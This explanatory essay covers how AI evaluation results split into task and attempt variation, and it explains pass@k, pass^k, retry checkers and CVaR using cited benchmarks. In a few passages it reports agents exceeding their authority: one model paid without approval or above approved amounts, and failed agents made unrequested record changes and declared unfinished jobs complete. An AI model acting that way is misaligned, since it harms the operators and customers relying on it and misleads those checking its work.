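# Tails over tasks and tails over attempts in summaries of AI capability

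## Two sources of variation in a success rate: the task and the attempt

Developers and outside evaluators measure what an AI system can do by giving it a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many it completes. The headline result is usually one number, the success rate. A rate of 50% can reflect two kinds of failure, and most real systems show some of both. The system may find half the tasks too hard and fail those same ones every time, or it may be erratic and complete a task on one attempt but fail it on another.

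The difference matters most to people who care about extreme results rather than average ones. A company that wants to leave an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools over many steps) unattended needs to know how bad its worst results are, while a government worried about AI help with cyberattacks needs to know how good the best results are. Statisticians call the two ends of a distribution its tails. But "the worst tenth of the results" is ambiguous. It could mean the worst tasks, the worst attempts at one task, or the worst attempts across all tasks pooled together, and which of two systems ranks higher can depend on which meaning a summary uses.

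### The table of results

Evaluation results can be arranged in a table with one column for each task and one row for each attempt. A task is a fixed problem with its prompt, environment and grading rule. An attempt, also called a "sample", "rollout" or "trial", is one run of a fixed system on one task. Each cell holds a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) lays out results this way, and the model below broadly follows the one in that paper.

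*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most papers on agents run each task exactly once and give the fraction solved. To measure how much this fraction varies between runs, the study ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into a language model's choice of each next piece of text, was set to zero. Small differences in floating-point arithmetic and in how servers batch their work still made runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then went on to a different solution.

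### A model in two steps

An evaluator first draws a task from a task distribution, which sets the weight with which each task is drawn or counted. On a fixed benchmark, the weights are normally equal. Each task has a success probability p, the long-run share of the tested system's attempts at it that succeed. The system then makes its attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p. This two-step model assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the task is fixed, one attempt's outcome carries no information about another's. That assumption can fail in practice.

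Milletarì and Kundu give an example with a population of two tasks. The evaluator draws the first task three times in four, and the system succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The evaluator draws the second one time in four, and the system succeeds on it with probability 0.8. The overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the evaluator drew the two tasks equally often, the rate would be 0.5, even though the system had not changed.

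Now write X for the outcome of one attempt at one randomly drawn task. The law of total variance splits its variance in two:

Var(X) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

Here E is the average over the task distribution, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single toss of a coin with bias p. This variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. The within-task term, E[p(1 − p)], therefore measures how unpredictable an attempt remains once the task is known. The between-task term, Var(p), measures how much the success probability varies between tasks. In the two-task example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both tasks and Var(p) is 0.0675, so the total variance is 0.2275.

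The literature has several names for the two parts of this split. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied the split to language models, calling the within-task part the "mean conditional variance" and the between-task part the "variance of the conditional mean". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them prediction variance and data variance, respectively.

The success rate μ determines the total variance, but not how it is split between the within-task and between-task terms. Because X is always 0 or 1, X² equals X, so the total variance is μ − μ². The within-task term is μ − E[p²] and the between-task term is E[p²] − μ², so E[p²] affects the split but cancels in the sum.

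The split between within-task and between-task variation can change while the total stays about the same. Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a code reasoning benchmark, at two temperatures. The within-task part was larger at 0.8 and the between-task part was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same at both.

### Two systems with the same average

At one extreme, system A succeeds half the time on every task. At the other, system B always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both have a success rate of 50% and a total variance of 1/4. All of A's variance is within tasks, since p is 1/2 for every task, and all of B's is between tasks, since p is always 0 or 1.

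The table below gives one possible set of results on six tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one attempt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| B, one attempt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| A, successes in ten attempts | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 50% |
| B, successes in ten attempts | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |

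With one attempt per task, each of A's results is a coin toss. So is each of B's, because a randomly drawn task has an even chance of being one that B solves. The two sets of results follow the same probability distribution, so no statistical test can distinguish A from B, however many tasks the evaluator adds. This is the simplest case of a general result that Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*: one attempt per task determines the average of p but nothing else about how p is spread, unless the average is exactly 0 or 1.

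Ten attempts per task are enough to tell A from B. On any one task, A produces ten identical results with probability 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512, while B produces them every time. The chance that A does so on all of six tasks is smaller than one in ten quadrillion. For a pair this extreme, two attempts per task would be enough given a couple of dozen tasks, because A's two results would differ on about half of them. Ten attempts also give a rough value of p for each task.

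It is rough, though. In the table, A's observed rates run from 30% to 70% although its true p is 50% on every task, and a careless reader would conclude that Task 4 is easier for it than Task 6. An empty column can mislead in a similar way. In *Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row, so some of those 83 may well have a p above zero.

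Real systems fall between A and B, and two systems with almost the same average can fall in noticeably different places. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks in which the agent deals with a simulated colleague. Claude Opus 5.5 met every requirement in 44.0% of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 42.5%, but 25 tasks are too few for that gap to be meaningful. Opus always failed on 7 tasks, always succeeded on 2, and sometimes succeeded on the other 16. Sol always failed on 11, always succeeded on 5, and sometimes succeeded on the other 9.

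The split can be calculated from the published figures. Two of the eight attempts at the same task, picked at random, both succeed 29.6% of the time for Opus and 36.3% for Sol, which estimates E[p²]. Subtracting this from the success rate gives a within-task variance of about 0.14 out of a total of 0.25 for Opus, and about 0.06 out of 0.24 for Sol, so Sol is a good deal closer to system B. These estimates are loose because there are only 25 tasks, but the difference between the two models is large.

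The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found a similar contrast in its *New Report*, published in February 2026. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic problem, and differences between questions made up more of the variation in the table results than in the logic results.

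Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object to accuracy as a sole measure because it cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. They propose scoring each task by (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks. This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so the score falls as the within-task term rises. A scores 0 and B scores 1. A system that fails at everything also scores 1, which is a reason to read the score only alongside the success rate.

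### Whose p it is, and where a task ends

p measures the difficulty of a task for one system under one grader. On the same task, p may be higher for another system or under a more lenient grader. Singh and Singh point out that p also changes with the limit on answer length and with the program that extracts the answer from the text.

The choice of grader can greatly affect results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined a safety benchmark on which language models judge the answers. The choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. In Rupawalla's banking tasks, the two judge models agreed on full success in 98.6% of attempts, but changing the judge moved the narrow lead in average partial credit from Opus to Gemini 4 Argon.

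The distinction between task and attempt also depends partly on how the evaluator chooses to count. Suppose a system always solves a problem in one wording and never in another. If each wording counts as a separate task, the system looks like B, with a p of 1 on one task and 0 on the other. If the evaluator treats both wordings as one task and picks one at random for each attempt, p is 1/2 and the system looks like A, even though its behavior is the same.

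Researchers differ on how to classify a reworded prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count rewordings, typos and stray characters as variation within one item. Rabanser and colleagues score plain reruns and rephrased prompts separately. Messing treats wording as a source of variance separate from the item and the rerun, and includes an agent's harness (the software that supplies its tools and runs its loop) under wording. Milletarì and Kundu instead count the harness as part of the system. The definition of a task given above fixes the prompt, so a reworded prompt makes a new task.

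Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's individual results to changes in the prompt's wording. That is an upper bound, because they ran each version once and so could not separate the effect of wording from the ordinary randomness of a rerun. Messing found that average accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instructions. Messing's variants were milder, but the two findings would be compatible even without that difference, because a rewording can change the results on many individual questions in both directions and leave the average almost unchanged.

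Sometimes the evaluator cannot choose whether variation falls among the tasks or among the attempts. In Rupawalla's tasks, a language model writes the simulated colleague's replies, so their wording differs from one attempt to the next and adds to the variation among attempts. For a forecast of how an agent will serve its next customer, this is probably the right place for it, since customers do not all phrase a request the same way.

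### Lower and upper tails

A tail over tasks is a summary of the tasks on which a system does worst, or best, after the attempts at each task have gone into an average. A tail over attempts is a summary of the worst, or best, outcomes among repeated attempts at the same task. For A and B the arithmetic is short:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the worst half of tasks | 50% | 0% |
| Chance that all of ten attempts at a random task succeed | 0.1% | 50% |
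| Success rate on the best half of tasks | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that at least one of ten attempts at a random task succeeds | 99.9% | 50% |

At the lower end A is the better system over tasks and B the better one over attempts. At the upper end the order is reversed in both cases. (Averaged over tasks, the chance that all k attempts succeed goes by the name pass^k, and the chance that at least one does by pass@k.)

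The lower tail matters for dependability, and safety engineers have long set their targets there. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's goal of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system. A and B call for different precautions. B's operator can keep the hopeless tasks away from it, if they can be recognised in advance. A has no such tasks, so its operator has to check each result and retry the failures.

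The severity of a failure also matters, but a table of ones and zeros doesn't record it. Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 both had a success rate of 36.5% on Rupawalla's tasks with a simulated colleague. On nine of those tasks, Rupawalla checked whether the agents followed the approval procedure for payments. Gemini acted without approval or above the approved amount in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment or took a similar action. Grok did so in none of its 67 such attempts.

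The upper tail is relevant to dangerous capability. A person who wants a system's help with an attack can pick the targets it handles best and discard the attempts that fail, so the average over a benchmark understates what he can get out of it. A single success can also be strong evidence when nobody expected it. Wang remarks that if a model solved an important open problem, no one would object to a sample size of one. But an attacker can rely on repeated attempts only if he can retry easily and tell a success from a failure. If a failed attempt alerts the victim or destroys the opportunity, the chance of success on the first attempt is the more relevant figure, even for the most dangerous task.

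## Scores for repeated attempts: at least one success, or success every time

Evaluators who run each task several times usually report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Milletarì and Kundu credit the standard way of estimating pass@k to Chen and colleagues, who tested language models on writing code in 2021. They credit pass^k to Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 benchmark τ-bench has agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules.

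If attempts at a fixed task are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k and all k succeed with probability p^k. For a single task, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, so pass@1 is another name for the success rate. When p is 0.7 and k is 3, pass@3 is 97.3% and pass^3 is 34.3%.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks:

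pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

pass^k = E[p^k]

As k grows, pass@k depends increasingly on how many tasks have p near 0, and pass^k on how many have p near 1. At k = 20, a task that the system completes half the time adds almost its full weight to pass@20 and almost nothing to pass^20. Twenty failures in a row are more likely than not only if p is below 3.4%, and twenty successes in a row only if p is above 96.6%. So pass@20 is roughly the share of tasks that the system has more than a slight chance of completing on any one attempt, while pass^20 is roughly the share that it almost never fails.

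### How differences between tasks change both scores

Suppose an evaluator knows only the success rate μ, the average of p over tasks, and puts it into the single-task formulas to get 1 − (1 − μ)^k and μ^k. These values are correct only if every task has the same p. Otherwise the first is too high and the second too low.

The proof is a case of Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions. For k of 2 or more, the graph of p^k curves upward between 0 and 1, so it never falls below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at μ gives:

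p^k ≥ μ^k + kμ^(k−1)(p − μ)

The average of p − μ over the tasks is zero, so averaging both sides removes the last term and gives E[p^k] ≥ μ^k. The same argument applied to the failure probability 1 − p, whose average is 1 − μ, gives E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (1 − μ)^k. The true pass@k is therefore at most the shortcut's value, 1 − (1 − μ)^k. Both inequalities are strict unless all tasks have the same p.

There are bounds on the other side too. A probability raised to a power can't exceed the probability itself, so pass^k is at most μ and pass@k is at least μ. Together:

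μ^k ≤ pass^k ≤ μ ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − μ)^k

System A from the previous section, which succeeds half the time on every task, has scores at the two outer ends of this chain. For System B, which always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, pass^k and pass@k both equal μ for every k. At k = 2, the spread in p changes each score by exactly the between-task variance. pass^2 is μ² + Var(p), and pass@2 is 1 − (1 − μ)² − Var(p). Both scores summarise a tail over attempts, but an evaluator can't calculate either without knowing how p varies over tasks.

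*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short online tutorial, takes the shortcut of cubing the average success rate. Its example is an agent that rebooks flights and handles 70% of requests correctly, for which it calculates a pass^3 of 34.3%. By the chain above, a 70% success rate is compatible with any pass^3 from 34.3% to 70% and any pass@3 from 70% to 97.3%. Milletarì and Kundu warn against the shortcut for the same reason, and tell evaluators to compute the score for each task before averaging.

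The tutorial describes its 34.3% as the chance that the agent handles three rebooking requests in a row. That is correct if three customers bring separately drawn requests, because each succeeds with probability 0.7 and all three succeed with probability 0.343, however much the requests differ in difficulty. pass^3, however, measures success on the same request three times. The two probabilities can differ greatly. System B has a pass^10 of 50%, but it completes ten randomly drawn tasks in a row only about once in a thousand tries. A high pass^k therefore shouldn't reassure an operator who plans to give an agent a long run of different jobs.

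### Two models with nearly the same success rate

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in customer service and internal support, such as changing a hotel booking, adding a driver to a car insurance policy or giving an employee access to a software system. The agent consults the company's policy, talks to a simulated user who holds some facts back until asked, and uses software tools to change records in a database. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up in exactly the required state. On 30 of the tasks, the agent's final message must also meet a requirement. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

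OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 came out about one point apart on a single attempt and very far apart on twenty:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 58.31% | 57.37% |
| pass@20 | 71.01% | 93.89% |
| pass^20 | 46.89% | 17.60% |
| Tasks with no success in 20 attempts | 147 | 31 |
| Tasks with some successes and some failures | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks with 20 successes in 20 attempts | 231 | 68 |

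The 95% intervals for the two success rates overlap almost completely, but those for pass@20 and pass^20 are far apart. If every task had been equally hard for Astra, its pass^20 would have been 0.5831^20, or about 0.002%, and its pass@20 would have been almost 100%. The actual figures are 46.89% and 71.01%, so its results must differ greatly between tasks. Astra is much like system B, since it got the same result on all twenty attempts at three quarters of the tasks.

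Kimi-K3 is closer to system A, but not very close: if every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.0015%. It solved nearly every task at least once but succeeded every time on only 68. On the tasks with mixed results, Astra succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Kimi-K3 in 55% (calculated from the counts), so nearly all of the contrast between them comes from how many tasks each system always solved or never solved.

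Most of the 147 tasks that Astra never solved can't be broken, because Kimi-K3 never solved only 31 tasks and so must have solved at least 116 of Astra's 147 at least once. A consistent misreading of a company's policy might explain some of Astra's failures. Each task has a single accepted end state, so an agent that reads a rule differently every time it attempts the task will fail all twenty attempts. Such a misreading might be easier to fix than a lack of skill, but the counts alone don't show which of the two caused the failures.

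The models also rank differently depending on the score. Astra ranks fifth of the 18 by pass@1, second by pass^20 and eleventh by pass@20. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate is 15 points lower than Astra's, but its pass@20 is nearly 14 points higher. The pattern is milder among the leaders. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have similar success rates (66.50% and 65.36%), but GPT-5.4 solved more tasks at least once (91.12% against 79.09%), while Opus solved more tasks every time (241 against 128).

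The published pass^20 figures tend to be too high because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.36 of a task. Grok-4.3 has a pass^20 of 0.72% even though it never completed any task all twenty times. The plain share of tasks completed every time is 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3, so the contrast between them is as large as before. The published figure for Opus, 47.53%, equals its plain share and may come from a different calculation, so it is safer to compare Opus and Astra by their counts of perfect tasks, which are 241 and 231.

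As in Rupawalla's banking tasks, some of the variation between attempts comes from the language model that plays the user. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 of its replies, from runs with 15 models that included neither Astra nor Kimi-K3. Two judge models labelled 6.3% of the replies as containing a contradiction or an unsupported consequential claim, although human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of those labels. An agent may fail because the simulated user gave it a false detail. The benchmark also counts server errors as failures. Such failures have little effect on pass@1 but can lower pass^20 substantially. An otherwise perfect agent that loses 1% of its attempts to them has a pass^20 of 82%.

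### What changed when a model was fine-tuned

Training can change one of these scores without changing another. Li and colleagues applied reinforcement fine-tuning to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model much smaller than Kimi-K3. In this method, a model makes many attempts at practice tasks, and training strengthens the behavior behind the successful ones. The practice tasks came from outside the benchmark, and the reward was the same strict success-or-failure verdict. The model's success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, slightly above Astra's.

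Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after training. The success rate rose in all five business areas, by between 3.9 percentage points (in retail) and 14.5 (in support for a bank's employees). The difference in pass@k was no longer statistically significant by k = 5, and the two versions were almost level by k = 20, but the estimates of pass^k were higher after training. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve and did little to extend the range of tasks it could solve.

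The arithmetic of the two scores fits this reading. Increasing p from 0.5 to 0.7 on a task adds 20 points to its pass@1 and raises its pass^5 from 3% to 17%, but its pass@20 can barely rise because it was already above 99.99%. Only tasks with p near zero can change pass@20 by much. The original model failed every attempt on 54 tasks, so even a perfect training run could have added no more than about 11 points to pass@20.

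The training recipe may also explain part of the result. Li and colleagues estimated how often the original model succeeded on each candidate practice task and dropped those below 8% or above 90%. Their training method compares eight attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between them. When all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the training replaced such groups with others. This gives the model few chances to improve on tasks where it almost never succeeds. The comparison covers one model under one recipe, so it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. Milletarì and Kundu note that pass@k before training neither predicts nor bounds performance after it.

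The almost unchanged pass@20 also hides changes in which tasks were solved. The original model failed every attempt on 54 tasks. The trained model solved 19 of these at least once and failed every attempt on the other 35. For pass@20 to stay level, the trained model must also have failed every attempt on about 19 tasks that the original had solved at least once. Much of this change could be luck, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 36% chance of failing all twenty. Across the whole benchmark, the observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90.

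### Why average failure falls so slowly with more attempts

The tasks with p near zero also determine how fast pass@k climbs as k grows. In 2024 Brown and colleagues gave language models many attempts at each of a set of mathematics and coding problems, in a paper called *Large Language Monkeys*. They found that the results followed a simple curve:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left-hand side is close to 1 − pass@k, the average chance that all k attempts fail. On this curve, that chance then falls roughly as a power of k. If b is 1, for example, doubling the number of attempts roughly halves it.

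Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the power law should be puzzling. On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially because each extra attempt multiplies it by the same factor. An exponential eventually drops far below any power of k. They reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia, an older family of openly released models, and 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. The chance that all attempts failed fell exponentially with k on each problem, but its average over the problems still followed a power law.

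The explanation lies in the mix of problems. After k attempts the system has almost certainly solved the problems with p well above 1/k and has almost certainly not solved those with p well below it. Average failure is therefore close to the share of problems with p below about 1/k, and how fast that share shrinks depends on how the problems are spread out near p = 0. Schaeffer and colleagues prove a theorem that makes this exact. Suppose that for small p the density of problems is close to C × p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Then, as k becomes large:

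−log(pass@k) ~ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1, and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is fixed. The main step of the derivation is to replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is close to it for small p. The integral of e^(−kp) × C × p^(b−1) over all positive p equals C × Γ(b) × k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b implies a density of that shape near zero.

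The simplest case is a benchmark on which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all k attempts fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). This is 1/11, or 9.1%, for ten attempts and about 1% for a hundred. System A also has a 50% success rate, but its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.1%, and its chance of failing a hundred times in a row is negligible.

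The uniform case also shows why retries lose value. The system fails k attempts in a row with probability 1/(k + 1) and k + 1 attempts with probability 1/(k + 2). After k failures, the next attempt therefore fails with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) and succeeds with probability 1/(k + 2). A first attempt at a random task succeeds half the time, but an eleventh attempt after ten failures succeeds only one time in twelve. The chance falls because a task the system has failed ten times is likely to be a hard one, not because the system has become worse.

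Variation in p across tasks lowers pass@k but raises pass^k. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of p^k is also 1/(k + 1), so pass^20 is 4.8%, compared with about one in a million if every task had p = 0.5. A cluster of tasks near p = 1 keeps pass^k up, just as a cluster near p = 0 keeps pass@k down.

Average failure doesn't always follow a power law. If no task has a p below 0.1, it falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If p is exactly zero on a tenth of the tasks, it levels off at 10% (the theorem's assumption of a density near zero excludes this case). The exponent b therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws turn up so often because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat curve. Schaeffer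 and colleagues also use the theorem to forecast pass@k for many more attempts than anyone has run, and such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about problems that no attempt has yet solved.

### When a retry is worth something

Some engineers think evaluators should rarely use pass@k. Brooker, who works at Amazon Web Services, calls the score "exponentially forgiving" in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* and compares an agent to a die. A six-sided die has about an 84% chance of showing at least one six in ten throws, and a twenty-sided die has a 99.4% chance of showing a given face at least once in a hundred throws, but neither is likely to show the chosen number on a single throw. He argues that almost anything looks impressive with a large enough k, while a person who has to try ten times to get one good result concludes that the product is junk.

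The comparison with a die overstates how much repeated attempts raise pass@k on a real benchmark. A die has the same chance of success on every throw, so it behaves like system A, the case in which pass@k rises fastest. Twenty attempts raised Astra's score only from 58% to 71%. But Brooker's point about users still holds, because few of them would count one success in twenty attempts as a solved problem.

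He prefers pass^k for agents that work in several steps, since people are satisfied only when all the steps work. This is a reasonable warning, but the steps of a job usually differ. If they succeed or fail independently, the job's chance of success is the product of their separate probabilities. A single step that almost always fails makes the whole job almost always fail. A high pass^k can hide such a step, as system B's ten tasks in a row showed.

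Brooker allows exceptions for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no person in the loop. The evaluator, or checker, matters most. It is a program or procedure that recognises a successful attempt. An operator who has one can run attempts until it accepts one, up to a limit of k, and his chance of getting a correct result is pass@k. Without a checker, he has no way to choose between the k results, and if he picks one at random his chance is p, the same as with a single attempt. Some fields have good checkers. In formal mathematics, for instance, a proof assistant verifies every step of a proof, and it doesn't matter how many failed proofs came before the valid one.

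Retrying usually takes a modest number of attempts. An operator who stops at the first success, or after k attempts, makes (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p attempts on average, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. With p = 0.05 and k = 20, the operator makes about 13 attempts on average and has a 64% chance of success.

A perfect checker would help some systems much more than others. On Thinkingbox, with up to 20 attempts per task, it would raise Kimi-K3 from 57% to 94% and Astra from 58% to 71%. It could also make an erratic system dependable on tasks it sometimes completes, though it wouldn't help on tasks where the system always fails. If a system succeeds on 55% of its attempts at a task, five checked attempts produce a success 98% of the time. With five checked attempts on each occasion, the chance of completing the task on all of twenty occasions rises from almost zero to 69%.

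Real checkers make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most where retries would otherwise help most. Imagine a checker that accepts every correct attempt and also accepts a share f of the incorrect ones. If the operator stops at the first accepted attempt, that attempt is correct with probability:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

More attempts can't raise the operator's chance of a correct result above this level. Li and colleagues measured f for some obvious signs of completion in 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 85% of the failures, the agent had declared the job finished without leaving a question open. In 81%, it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67%, the last tool response also contained no error message. If the strictest of these tests accepted every correct attempt, the operator could still raise his success rate only to about 60% on a task with p = 0.5, and to 7% on a task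 with p = 0.05. A checker that accepted only 1% of incorrect attempts would raise the limit for the harder task to 84%.

The operator also needs to be able to restart from the same state. Thinkingbox resets its database before every attempt, so a failed attempt uses only time and computing. Outside the benchmark, any changes the agent made would remain. In 43% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had made a change to the records that the task didn't call for. A company would have to find and reverse that change before letting the agent try again, and if the agent had refunded the wrong customer, the company might not get the money back.

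## Conditional value-at-risk: the average of the worst cases, and which cases are counted

pass@k and pass^k count every failure alike, however much harm it does. Banks and insurers face losses of very different sizes, and they have a standard summary of the bad end: take the worst tenth of cases, or some other fraction, and average the losses in it. This average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall or tail value-at-risk. AI researchers have borrowed it for evaluating systems and for training them, but they don't agree on what a case is. It can be a task, an attempt at one particular task, or any attempt at any task.

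### Value-at-risk and the average beyond it

Let L be the loss in one case, where a larger L is worse, and let q be the fraction of cases that makes up the tail. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the cutoff where the tail begins, the smallest number t such that at most a fraction q of cases have losses above t. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction q of cases.

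*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in terms of rewards, restated here as losses. A run loses 1 with probability 0.04, loses 0.5 with probability 0.08, and otherwise loses nothing. With q = 0.1, the VaR is 0.5, because only 4% of runs lose more than that. The worst tenth contains all the runs that lose 1 and enough of the runs that lose 0.5 to fill the remaining 6%. The CVaR is therefore (0.04 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.7.

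In 2000 Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that the CVaR is also the answer to a minimisation problem:

CVaR(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q

To see why, set t equal to the VaR. Every case in the tail loses at least t, and the expected excess over t, divided by q, is the average excess in the tail, so the sum is the average loss in the tail. No other t gives a smaller sum. Raising t slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by P(L > t)/q times that amount. The sum therefore falls while more than a fraction q of cases lie above t, and rises once fewer do. In the example, the formula again gives 0.5 + (0.04 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.7.

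The formula also handles ties at the cutoff correctly, which matters because they are common in benchmark results. Many papers, including *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019), define CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR. This definition works when outcomes vary continuously. On a pass/fail benchmark with a failure rate of 5% and q = 0.1, however, the VaR is a loss of 0, so every outcome is at or beyond it and this definition gives the plain average, 0.05. The correct value is 0.5, because half of the worst tenth of attempts are failures.

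Differences in notation can also cause confusion. For rewards, CVaR averages the lowest values rather than the highest, and some authors write the level as 1 − q, so "CVaR at 0.95" in one paper and "CVaR at 0.05" in another can both refer to the worst 5%.

VaR, the older measure in finance, has two faults. It does not depend on the size of the losses beyond the cutoff. If the worst runs in the example lost 100 instead of 1, the VaR would still be 0.5, while the CVaR would rise from 0.7 to 40.3. VaR can also make spreading risk look dangerous. Suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 0.08. With q = 0.1, each loan has a VaR of zero. A bank that holds both has a 15.4% chance of losing at least 100, so the pair has a VaR of 100. The CVaR is 80 for each loan and 106.4 for the pair, which is less than the sum of the two loans' CVaRs, 160.

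In 1999, Artzner and three colleagues listed the properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it had all of them. One is that the risk of a combined holding never exceeds the sum of the separate risks, which is true of CVaR but not of VaR. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) mentions banking regulation among the fields that now use CVaR.

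### Four ways to take the tail

An evaluator with results by task and attempt has at least four options, named in the table below. Here L is the loss on one attempt at one randomly drawn task.

| Name | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Pooled CVaR | Put all attempts at all tasks in one list and average the worst fraction q |
| Task CVaR | Average the loss over the attempts at each task, then average the worst fraction q of tasks |
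| Attempt CVaR | Average the worst fraction q of attempts at each task, then average over all tasks |
| Two-level CVaR | Average the worst fraction q of attempts at each task, then average the worst fraction q of tasks by that figure |

Consider stronger versions of systems A and B, each with a success rate of 90% on ten tasks. A now succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task. B always succeeds on nine tasks and never on the tenth. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and q is 0.1, the results are:

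| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Task CVaR | 0.1 | 1 |
| Attempt CVaR | 1 | 0.1 |
| Pooled CVaR | 1 | 1 |
| Two-level CVaR | 1 | 1 |

The worst tenth of the tasks is a single task. A fails it 10% of the time, as it does every other task, and B fails it every time. Within each task, the worst tenth of A's attempts are all failures, so every task contributes a loss of 1 to A's attempt CVaR. For B, only the task it always fails contributes any loss. A paper that reports "CVaR at 10%" without saying which cases it averages could therefore put either system far ahead, or neither.

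The tie in the pooled figures is no accident. If a fraction f of all attempts fail, the worst fraction q contains every failure when f is below q and nothing but failures otherwise. So for pass/fail outcomes:

pooled CVaR = min(1, f/q)

This formula depends on the system only through its failure rate. The pooled CVaR ranks systems with f below q in the same order as the success rate does, and all the others tie at 1, so it can lose information contained in the success rate but can't add any. Bourigault and colleagues prove a version for losses of any size. If fewer than a fraction q of runs have any loss, the worst fraction q contains all the losses, and the CVaR is the average loss over all runs divided by q.

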